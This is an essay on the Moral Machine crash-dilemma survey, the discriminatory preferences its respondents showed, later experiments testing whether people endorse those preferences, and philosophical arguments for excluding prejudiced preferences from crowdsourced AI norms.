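# Filtering prejudiced and discriminatory preferences out of crowdsourced AI norms

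## The Moral Machine survey and the preferences it recorded

The Moral Machine is a website where members of the public choose who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes, and the next dilemma appears.

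Responses to the Moral Machine survey are crowdsourced moral data, meaning answers to moral questions that researchers collect from many people, usually online, and that someone might use to set how a machine behaves. Ethicists have not agreed on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and asking the public seems a fair way to decide. But visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare women over men, athletes over large people, and executives over homeless people, so a car that acted on all their answers would value a homeless person's life less than an executive's. Anyone who wants to use the data without that result needs a filter, which is any rule that removes, discounts or overrides some preferences before they shape a machine's behaviour. People dispute whether such a rule can rest on anything besides its writer's own ethics.

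### From answers to a machine's rule

Turning survey answers into a car's behaviour takes four steps: asking people, modelling each person, combining the models and encoding the result. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) carried out the first three in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, and showed how a car could use the combined model.

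The Moral Machine website shows a visitor two outcomes and records the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, and how many there are in total.

The model of each person has a weight for each of the 23 numbers, chosen to make that person's recorded choices as likely as possible. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. If x and z are two outcomes and β is the person's list of weights, the modeled probability that the person prefers x to z is Φ(β·x − β·z). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a wide gap into near certainty. For example, if a person's weights are −1 for each executive killed and −0.6 for each homeless person killed, killing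 one homeless person scores 0.4 higher than killing one executive. The modeled probability that this person would spare the executive is therefore Φ(0.4), or about 0.66.

The system averages the weights of the individual models, counting every visitor once, so the largest group of visitors influences the result most. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyzes how fair this is between groups. A car would need to store only the average weights. In a crash, its software would use them to score each available outcome and choose the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the common voting rules would all accept this choice, so the car gets the result of an election among 1.3 million people without holding one. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes each, the averaged weights agreed 98.2% of the time with a vote among the individual models, so averaging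 loses little. The individual models may still be inaccurate, since each is based on about 14 answers. In simulations with invented voters, even 30 answers per person produced the correct winner only 84.3% of the time.

A filter can act at several points between the survey and the finished rule. The survey's designer can leave out a feature such as race, so that it never receives a weight. An analyst can delete certain answers, such as every choice between a homeless person and an executive, or can drop or discount certain respondents, such as those who never spared a man over a woman. An engineer can change the finished rule by giving executives and homeless people equal weight, or by letting a law override the score. Noothigattu and colleagues built in such an override, so the vote applies only when technical means of escape and legal constraints have all failed to settle the matter. They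 kept sex and profession among the features and conceded that this may be contentious.

What a filter should catch depends on whether the objection to a preference is that it is prejudiced or that it is discriminatory. A prejudiced preference comes from hostility, contempt or a false belief about a group, as when a respondent saves an executive over a homeless person because he despises homeless people or thinks they are all thieves. A discriminatory preference treats people worse because of a personal characteristic, whatever its motive. A respondent who saves a girl over an old woman because the girl has more years ahead of her may feel no ill will towards the old, but has still ranked the two by age. Many preferences are both, but some are prejudiced without being discriminatory on their face. For example, a respondent might want the car to hit jaywalkers because he imagines that most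 of them are immigrants, even though his answer distinguishes people only by their conduct.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the objection that answers to the Moral Machine survey may express "mere personal desires and prejudices." This objection is hard to act on because the survey recorded people's choices but not their reasons. An analyst can find discriminatory preferences by checking which characters respondents spared less often, but can't tell which preferences came from prejudice without knowing the respondents' motives.

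### How the survey worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, is the main analysis of the survey. It covers 39.61 million decisions made by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017, on a site that eventually offered ten languages.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six of them concern who the victims are: their species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six attributes about the victims and one entirely random, and the three situational attributes varied at random throughout. Each side held between one and five characters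 from a cast of 20:

- a man, a woman, a pregnant woman and a baby in a stroller
- a boy, a girl, an elderly man and an elderly woman
- a large man, a large woman, a male athlete and a female athlete
- a male executive, a female executive, a male doctor and a female doctor
- a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat

There were some 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. The characters appeared as small drawings, and visitors could click a button to read a description of them. Those who read the descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who did not, so Awad and colleagues suggested that the published figures may understate the preferences.

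Most of the comparisons were carefully matched. In a dilemma about sex, every female character on one side had a male counterpart on the other, such as a female doctor against a male doctor, so that occupation could not affect the result. Dilemmas about age and fitness kept the sexes matched in the same way. Dilemmas about status were matched less closely. The software sorted characters by what the designers called social value, with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom, the plain man and woman in the middle, and executives, doctors and the pregnant woman at the top. For the published result, Awad and colleagues compared only the homeless person with the male and female executives, and noted that they did not endorse valuing some humans above others. The "status" preference therefore covers only two extremes. It does not show how respondents would rank a nurse and a lawyer,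 and an engineer who used it as a general scale of social worth would have to make up most of the rankings.

### What respondents preferred

The results are nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Each is the change in the probability that a character is spared when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. If visitors faced 1,000 dilemmas with a younger group on one side and an older group on the other, and spared the younger group in 745 of them, the young would survive with probability 0.745 and the old with probability 0.255. The difference, 0.49, is the AMCE that Awad and colleagues found for age. The software shuffled the other attributes, such as whether the young group was in the car or on the crossing, so their effects average out.

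An AMCE of 0.49 for saving the young means that about three choices in four went that way, not that 49% of people preferred to save the young. Every dilemma that counted towards an attribute set one value of it against the opposite value, so the share of choices on the winning side is (1 + AMCE)/2. The table gives that share beside the nine AMCEs, which *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists in full.

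| Attribute | Respondents tended to spare | Over | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | more characters | fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | the young | the elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawfulness | legal crossers | jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Status | executives | homeless people | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitness | the fit | the large | 0.16 | 58% |
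| Sex | women | men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Position | pedestrians | passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | those spared if the car stays on course | those spared if it swerves | 0.06 | 53% |

Four of the nine preferences, those based on age, status, fitness and sex, are discriminatory in the sense defined above. Status stands out because respondents cared as much about whether a victim was an executive or homeless as about whether a pedestrian was obeying the signal.

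Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters, using the random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on its side. Respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often; the probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an ordinary adult. They spared the criminal less often than the dog, and only the cat ranked lower. The preference for humans over pets was the strongest in the survey and is the one ethicists are least likely to object to, but it had an exception for the criminal, presumably because respondents thought he had forfeited his claim to be spared.

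An AMCE is an average over choices, so very different populations can produce the same value. The figure of 0.12 for sex could arise if every respondent leaned slightly towards women and spared them 56% of the time. It could also arise if 12% of respondents always spared the women and the other 88% had no view and chose at random, because 12% plus half of 88% is 56%. An analyst could filter out the preference in the second population by discounting a minority of respondents, but not in the first, where every respondent shares it.

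Some 490,000 visitors filled in an optional questionnaire on their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues split them into opposed groups on each trait, such as old and young, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. Both men and women spared women more often, and the preference was stronger among women, so excluding all the men would make it larger. An analyst therefore could not remove any objectionable preferences by leaving one of these groups out of the average.

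The size of an AMCE also depends on which characters the designers paired. Young characters always faced older ones, and the main results left out dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides. Awad and colleagues calculated that giving these like-against-like dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and would increase those of the three situational attributes. For example, when both groups are the same age, either group survives half the time. Including these dilemmas would therefore lower the overall survival rate of the young from 74.5% to about 62% and raise that of the old to about 38%. The gap would shrink from 0.49 to roughly 0.25 without any respondent changing their mind. Awad and colleagues had a sound reason for leaving these dilemmas out, since they would have made comparison among the nine attributes unfair, but the gap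 between "strong" and "weak" preferences is partly a result of the survey's design.

Researchers still use these numbers with nothing removed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's alignment as the distance between its nine AMCEs and the human nine. A model that matched people on everything else but was indifferent to status, fitness and sex would be about 0.40 away from the human average, and would score as worse aligned than one that favoured executives over homeless people as strongly as people do on average. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes scores that rescale each country's values so that the weakest preference found in any country becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. A zero marks the least unequal country, which may still be some way from treating people equally.

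### Differences between countries

Preferences varied considerably around the worldwide averages. Awad and colleagues computed nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries, along with France and some territories under French influence.

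The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets. Preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about the same in all clusters. The clusters resemble an established map of world cultures drawn from other surveys, which counts in favour of the data. But some country profiles rest on very few answers. A country with 101 respondents who each finished one session contributes about 200 answers on age, while the country with the most respondents contributes nearly 900,000.

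In countries with more economic inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, respondents more strongly favoured sparing executives over homeless people. The rank correlation was 0.41 across 98 countries, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Awad and colleagues suggested two explanations. People who encounter inequality every day may come to accept it in their moral judgments, or egalitarian norms may limit both the inequality a country tolerates and the inequality its people endorse in the game. Under either explanation, the preference for higher-status people seems to reflect the respondent's society more than an independent judgment about whose life matters. That is a reason to suspect prejudice, but not proof of it. The preference for sparing the young also varies with culture and is stronger in individualistic countries (a correlation of 0.43 across 87 countries). Few people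 would conclude from this alone that it is a mistake, and a filter that removed every preference with a social cause would leave very few.

The correlation also has a weakness. Visitors chose to come to the site, and the kind of person who finds an internet game, originally in English, about self-driving cars may differ between equal and unequal countries. If only better-off people took part in unequal countries, differences in who answered could explain some of the correlation.

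### What the design cannot show

Self-selection affects the whole data set. About 70% of the respondents who gave their sex were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. To test the effect of this, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census figures on age, sex, income and education. The results barely changed, apart from the preference for pedestrians. This is partly reassuring, but the method assumes that people who play the Moral Machine think like people of the same age, sex, income and education who do not.

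Reweighting responses across countries is harder, partly for ethical reasons. Awad and colleagues considered three options: taking respondents as they came, which gives most weight to countries such as the United States where the site was popular; counting every country equally, so that Luxembourg matters as much as India; or weighting countries by population, so that India and China dominate. They judged each option both justifiable and open to criticism, and kept the first. Averaging the world's moral views therefore requires deciding whose views to count and how much, even before deciding which preferences are objectionable.

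Every choice was also forced. A visitor who thought the car should ignore sex still had to choose whether the men or the women died. Visitors could express that view only after the session, in an optional questionnaire with a slider for each of the nine attributes, and Awad and colleagues left the slider answers out of their 2018 analysis. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explained that they deliberately limited each dilemma to two outcomes so that nobody could avoid the choice by picking a comfortable answer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent preference for inequality to this format. Testing their claim requires experiments that offer a third answer.

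The dilemmas also specified with certainty who everyone was and who would die, whereas real cars must act on probabilities. The philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) point out in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* that knowing people favor an infant over a pensioner does not help a car weigh a 10% chance of killing the infant against a 50% chance of killing the pensioner. That requires knowing how much more the infant's life counts, but the AMCE records only how often people chose to spare the infant.

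None of the survey's 20 characters has a race, nationality or religion, although the optional questionnaire asked visitors about their own religious views. Lazar and Klein approved of leaving out race and nationality, on the ground that we do not pander to all prejudices. Members of the Moral Machine team later wrote, in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, that racist, sexist and homophobic biases would be a bad foundation for the moral decisions of AI systems. Yet their survey included sex while excluding race. In 2017, a German ethics commission set a standard for self-driving cars that prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. To meet it, the survey's designers would have had to drop age, sex, fitness and status as well.

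By leaving race out of the survey, the designers filtered preferences before collecting any responses. Filtering is hardest to examine at this stage. Anyone can look up how strongly respondents favoured executives, argue over whether to discard that result, and work out how discarding it would change the finished rule. The survey has no such result for race, so its data cannot show whether respondents would have favoured their own race slightly, strongly or not at all, or how much of the apparent agreement across the world depends on that omission.

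## Experiments on whether people stand by these preferences

In later experiments, psychologists and philosophers offered people the third answer that the Moral Machine lacked, let them correct what their earlier choices implied, or asked them to pick a rule before they knew whom it would hurt. Most respondents then stopped favouring women, fit people and executives. Researchers disagree on whether they also stopped favouring the young, because the two largest data sets give opposite results.

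### Adding an equality option

Bigman and Gray replaced the Moral Machine's drawings with a plain policy question for each attribute, such as whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. Their first study surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 1,129 could choose only between the two answers. The other 1,223 also had an equality option, which in this example read "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

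When people had only two answers to choose from, 96.1% would save children over the elderly and 87.7% would save women over men. When equality was offered as a third answer, 77.3% chose it in the question about age and only 22.2% would save children, according to the supplementary tables that Paulo and colleagues cite. In the question about sex, 97.9% chose equality and about 2% favoured either women or men.

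Bigman and Gray took their two-answer results as a close match to the Moral Machine. The direction matches, but the sizes do not, since Moral Machine visitors spared women in only 56% of choices. When a question mentions only sex, even a slight leaning settles the answer, whereas a Moral Machine visitor could decide by the traffic signal or the number of victims instead. The 87.7% figure is therefore poor evidence of how much people care about saving women, and the answers of the people who had a third choice support this.

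However, the equality option was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some respondents may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. Responses to the question about numbers support this, as 39.7% chose to treat a large group and a small group equally, although almost nobody wants a car to kill more people than it has to.

For the second study, with 843 American respondents from an online panel, Bigman and Gray rewrote the third answer so that the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", and likewise for the other attributes. Support for treating ages equally fell to 61.1%, while 38.8% would save the young. Only 17.9% still chose the neutral answer on numbers, while 81.6% would save the larger group. Preferences based on sex, fitness and status remained rare, with 92.6% of respondents wanting the car to ignore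 sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. A small majority, 53.1%, wanted it to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

Comparing the two studies suggests that the wording shifted responses by about 16 percentage points on age and 5 on sex. These estimates are rough because the samples also differed. The second study used a convenience panel with an average age of about 35, and younger people may be more willing to save the young.

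In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of victims and whether it would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features, such as age, sex and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But respondents who wanted to prioritize children and not executives had to accept both preferences or neither, so the result cannot show that people reject the use of age on its own.

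### What Moral Machine users did with the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed slider answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, which they had left out of their 2018 analysis. Each slider ran between two poles, such as a baby and an elderly person, and the midpoint meant that both should count the same. The software set each slider to a rough estimate of the preference implied by the user's own choices, and the user could then move it. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

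Users still clearly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old and legal crossers over jaywalkers. The dilemmas had shown only weak preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians, women and fit people, and on each of these four attributes the most common final position was the midpoint.

Status was the only attribute on which users' stated views differed from their choices. In the dilemmas, they had favoured executives as strongly as legal crossers, but on the sliders they kept the preference for legal crossers and moved status to the middle. Awad and colleagues inferred that the dilemmas had revealed an implicit bias against low-status victims, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

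They also defended the two-answer format by pointing out that every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so a visitor who thought age should not matter could ignore it and decide by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the preference for the young would have come out near zero. This is a fair reply to the claim that the format forced people to discriminate by age. But as the result for status demonstrates, it does not show that those who let age decide would endorse a policy of doing so.

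### Why the answers on age differ

Wording accounts for part of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues noted that the equality option could also have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They found that rewording the option reduced support for it by 16 to 27 points on half of Bigman and Gray's questions. Three in five respondents to the second study still wanted the car to ignore age.

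Paulo and colleagues suggest that the slider users may have wanted to stay consistent. Each had just made 13 choices and then saw a slider already set to match them, so moving it a long way would have meant admitting that the choices were wrong. This probably had some effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same people, on the same page, moved the status slider away from a starting point that their own choices had set. If the wish for consistency had been strong enough to preserve the preference for the young, it should have preserved the one for executives too.

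The two groups of respondents also differed. The slider users had sought out a website about deadly dilemmas for self-driving cars and then volunteered to explain their choices. Most Moral Machine visitors were in their twenties or thirties, whereas about a quarter of the participants in Bigman and Gray's first study were in their late fifties or older. The two teams also measured slightly different things. A slider records a mild preference for the young as a position a little off centre, but someone with that preference might well pick equality when choosing among three policies.

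Paulo and colleagues also see a problem with the word "equally". It could mean that the car should ignore who the victims are, that it should choose between them at random, or only that every life has the same worth, which is compatible with saving the larger group. Respondents who chose equality may have meant any of these, and some might have objected to the others. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time.

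In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tried to remove the ambiguity by separating impartiality, which only forbids a car to consider who the victims are, from the rule the car then uses to decide what to do. Their 102 participants chose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. For each pair, they could save one, save the other or choose a rule that ignored the difference. There were three such rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Every participant saw all nine combinations of pair and rule.

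Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time overall. They chose it most often when the rule was to stay on course (76%), and less often when it was to choose at random (67%) or to alternate (61%). The share varied more between the pairs of victims, as the table shows alongside the earlier results.

| Preference | Wanted the car to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second study | Chose an impartial rule, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman | Most common answer on the sliders |
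|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 92.6% | 89.5% | Treat equally |
| Fit over unfit | 88.8% | Not asked | Treat equally |
| High over low status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Treat equally |
| Young over old | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favour the young |
| More lives over fewer | 17.9% | Not asked | Favour more lives |

When the neutral answer spelled out what the car would do, 59% chose to save the child. With 102 participants, this share could easily be off by up to ten points, and Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman caution against a direct comparison with the earlier figures because nobody in their experiment answered a general question about equality. Still, the shift is in the same direction as the one that accompanied the change in wording between Bigman and Gray's two studies. The more concretely researchers describe the consequence of ignoring age, the fewer people want the car to ignore it, whereas answers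 about sex hardly change.

The lower figure for status may have a different cause. The experiment paired the homeless person with a doctor, whereas the Moral Machine's published result used executives. Some respondents may have chosen the doctor because doctors save other people, a reason that does not apply to executives.

### Outrage at cars that choose their victims

Researchers can also test whether people stand by a preference by showing them a machine that acts on it. De Freitas and Cikara (2021), in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, measured moral outrage at cars that killed someone because of the victim's group and at cars that killed without regard to group. The deliberate choice caused more outrage, even when the victim came from the group respondents cared less about. People were angrier at a car that chose to kill an elderly person instead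 of a child than at one that killed a child without considering age.

This complicates the evidence that the preference for the young survives. Many people who say they would save the child are apparently still offended by a car programmed to single out the old. Both responses are sincere, so a survey that records only the first will mislead an engineer about how the public would receive the car. However, people can be outraged by a described accident and still defend the policy behind it after thinking it over.

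De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice to deliberate selection. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) also found a preference for randomised outcomes, both in hypothetical cases and when participants' decisions had real incentives. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman interpret these results differently. They think people accept random choice because it is impartial, and their own participants preferred staying on course to random choice.

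### Tossing a coin over kidneys and newborns

Surveys about medical care give respondents a more familiar way to decline a choice: tossing a coin. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. Sixty participants had to name a patient in each of 15 cases. Another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30%.

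The results also allow an estimate of how the people who flipped a coin would have voted if forced to choose. The less popular patient in each case received 16.6% of the votes in the group that had to choose, and 11.3% of the votes that named a patient in the group that could flip a coin. If the coin-flippers had been indifferent, forcing them to choose would have split their votes evenly and raised the less popular patients' share to 22.7%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, the actual share of 16.6% implies that people who would rather have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about seven times in ten when they had to choose. A forced-choice survey therefore counts leanings that respondents would prefer not to act on, and gives them the same weight as firm convictions. This is one plausible explanation for why visitors to the Moral Machine favoured executives.

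McElfresh and colleagues pooled the 15 cases, so their figures do not show whether respondents chose the coin more often over age than over drinking. In about 70% of answers, respondents still ranked one patient above the other when a coin was available.

In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016), Arora, Savulescu and colleagues asked 109 people, most of them American, to choose between two critically ill newborns for a single intensive care bed, varying one feature at a time. Respondents were told that the infant without the bed would probably die. They could admit the infant with the better outlook, admit the other or toss a coin. When one infant would live for 40 years and the other for 41, two thirds tossed the coin. When the chances of survival were 49% and 51%, 52.7% admitted the infant with the higher chance, and three quarters did so when the gap was ten percentage points. People evidently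 don't see a small enough difference in benefit as a reason to prefer one life to another.

For disability, by contrast, a majority favoured the less disabled infant at every level of disability, including when the choice was between a mild disability and none. The share hardly varied with severity. When one infant would be moderately disabled and the other severely, 80% admitted the first and 16% tossed a coin. Respondents kept this discriminatory preference although the survey gave them an easy way to avoid it.

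The preference against disabled infants persisted when respondents did not have to choose between infants. Arora and colleagues also asked about single infants when there were enough beds for everyone. Some 85% of respondents moderately or strongly agreed to admit an infant who would be mildly disabled, but only 43% agreed for an infant who would be severely disabled. For an infant with a 10% chance of survival, 65% agreed. Respondents who consistently chose the better outcome under scarcity also gave more weight to survival, lifespan and cost when beds were plentiful, but there was no such link for disability. That may mean that something other than a general wish to do the most good influenced the answers about disability, though a missing correlation among 109 respondents is weak evidence. Arora and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so we cannot tell how many answers came from contempt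 or false beliefs about disabled people and how many from concern for the child's quality of life.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people can find fair rules by choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the affected people they will be. This method looks promising for filtering prejudice out of survey answers because it keeps people from favouring their own side. Experimenters have found that it changes what people choose, but they have seldom tried it on discriminatory preferences.

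Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people in a dilemma. When they then answered the ordinary version, they were more likely than others to sacrifice one person to save several, to give money to the more effective of two charities and to favour self-driving cars that minimise deaths. These dilemmas set the number of people helped against other moral concerns, and participants were never asked to rank victims by a personal characteristic.

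Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for five studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant joined a group that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were in fact computer programs. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of four positions, which ranged from a very low expected harvest to the highest. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst off first or maximise the group's total harvest. Those who chose before learning their position were more likely to want help for the worst off, and more likely to stand by that choice afterwards. But the disadvantage came from a position in a game rather than from sex, age or disability, and participants had no reason to despise the worst-off member.

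Two experiments bear on discriminatory preferences, and in both the preference persisted behind the veil. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people during the Covid-19 pandemic whether a ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Behind the veil, participants moved towards saving the younger one. The change was greatest among older participants, who opposed saving the younger patient without the veil. Arora and colleagues reworded two of their own cases as policies that would apply to a respondent's future child, whose condition the respondent did not yet know. The share favouring the less disabled infant went from 80% to 77%, which was not a significant change. In the case of two infants with a 20% and a 60% chance of survival, the share favouring the one with the better chance went from 93% to 89%.

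Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of being the parent of either infant does better if doctors always treat the one with the 60% chance of survival. Their child then has a 30% chance of surviving (0.5 × 60%), compared with 20% if the doctors toss a coin. When the infants differ in disability instead and treatment would save either one, the child has a 50% chance whether doctors always treat the infant with the milder disability or toss a coin. The choice then depends only on whether the person would rather have a surviving child with the milder disability. The veil hides only the person's own position, so someone who thinks a disabled life is worth less still holds that opinion behind it.

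### Which preferences survive

Respondents disown the preferences for women and for fit people most clearly. These preferences were weak in the Moral Machine, and in every test that included them, ignoring the characteristic was either the choice of a large majority or the most common answer. The preference for executives over homeless people was strong, but the users who had shown it dropped it when they could answer with a slider, and more than four in five of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected it. The evidence is good enough to say that an average of forced choices does not reflect what most people want on these three points.

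Between a fifth and three fifths of respondents still prefer the young when they can choose a neutral answer, depending on how the researchers describe that answer, and the preference is stronger when respondents reason behind a veil of ignorance. Respondents also stand by a preference for less disabled infants, although the evidence comes from one small survey. Engineers who discarded only the preferences that respondents disown would therefore still have to deal with these two discriminatory ones.

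Some people may disown these preferences out of politeness. Awad and colleagues warned that a direct question about equality invites people to give the respectable answer, and favouring children is more respectable than favouring the rich. Bigman and Gray accept that people who perpetuate inequality often say they believe in equality, but argue that what people want from a self-driving car is separate from how they themselves behave.

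None of these experiments covered race, where this would matter most. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites smaller studies of similar dilemmas in which many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. Bigman and Gray suggest that a forced choice between black and white victims could well reveal a racial bias in the average answer without showing that anyone wants to share the road with racist cars. That is a reasonable guess given the results for status, but Bigman and Gray offer it as a thought experiment, without data.

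## Philosophical arguments for excluding prejudiced preferences

Discarding a preference is easy to justify when respondents disown it, but harder when they hold it sincerely and would repeat it if asked again. Philosophers and economists faced this problem long before anyone crowdsourced ethics for machines, because of utilitarianism. Utilitarians believe the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Many of them measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, so the total includes the preferences of bigots. Philosophers use the term "laundering" for removing such preferences before adding up the rest.

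Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a severely prejudiced majority finds disagreeable. A utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, himself a utilitarian, replied that no real bigots want this intensely enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones. If removal harms each victim 1,000 times as much as it benefits each bigot, the total benefit exceeds the total harm once there are more than 1,000 bigots per victim. Crowdsourcing easily produces such ratios, since more than two million people answered the Moral Machine survey and presumably few of them were homeless.

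### Dworkin on external preferences

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, proposed a general rule for excluding prejudiced preferences. It appeared in his 1976 essay on university admissions in The New York Review of Books and, slightly reworded, in his book *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He wanted to explain why the University of Texas had wronged Sweatt, a black applicant whom its law school rejected under a whites-only law, even if segregation satisfied more Texans than it frustrated.

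Dworkin imagined a Texas admissions committee with no prejudices of its own. Its members might have noticed that commercial law firms could not afford to hire black lawyers, however skilled, and that former students would give less money to an integrated school. They might have concluded, perhaps correctly, that segregation served the general welfare. An engineer who has no ill will toward homeless people but programs a self-driving car to follow the public's average preferences is in much the same position.

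Dworkin's objection depends on a distinction between personal and external preferences. A personal preference is about the goods or opportunities a person wants for himself, and an external preference is about what other people should get. A white applicant has a personal preference for segregation if he wants it because it improves his chance of a place, and an external one if he wants black people kept out because he despises them. If officials count only personal preferences, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends on how much he wants it and how many others want something incompatible. If they count external preferences too, it also depends on what other people think of him.

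Suppose Alice and Ben are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine. Each wants it, so the count is one to one and a coin toss would be fair. Three healthy bystanders despise Ben's ethnic group and want Alice to have the dose. If their preferences count, the count becomes four to one and Ben's chance falls from one half to zero, although no one else needs the medicine. Even if Ben were three times as ill as Alice and his preference therefore had three times the weight, he would lose four to three.

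Dworkin applied the rule to kindly preferences too. If people who never swim support a new swimming pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from an admirer's. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting", the phrase critics focused on.

Dworkin also noted that personal and external preferences are often mixed. A white student's wish for white classmates is personal in form, but it usually rests on contempt for black people or on racist political beliefs. Where prejudice is widespread, nobody can separate the two. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian argument for disadvantaging a despised group is always unfair unless someone can show that the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice. This test suits crash surveys, which recorded people's choices but not their motives, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants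 to use the preference.

### Harsanyi and Rawls on what deserves weight

Dworkin sorted preferences by whose life they concern, while the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi sorted them by the attitude behind them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of total utility. In a passage that the political philosopher Robert Goodin quotes in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Harsanyi argued that we should care about satisfying other people's preferences because of human sympathy, and that sympathy cannot oblige us to help sadists cause suffering, however many sadists would enjoy it.

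Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on factual errors, so his theory covers all three sources of prejudiced preferences: hostility, contempt and false belief. But it misses many discriminatory preferences because, as Chang notes, Harsanyi let altruistic preferences count, including people's extra concern for family and friends. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and more pleased when white people do. Harsanyi's rule would not exclude this man's preference, because he wishes nobody harm, but Dworkin's rule would. A policy that added up millions of such preferences would favour white people.

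John Rawls argued for a similar exclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) without appealing to sympathy. In his theory, people first agree on principles of justice behind the veil of ignorance and then pursue their own aims within those principles. If a person can satisfy a desire only by violating justice, the desire has no value and does not need to be weighed against anything. Someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty than himself therefore has no claim to that enjoyment.

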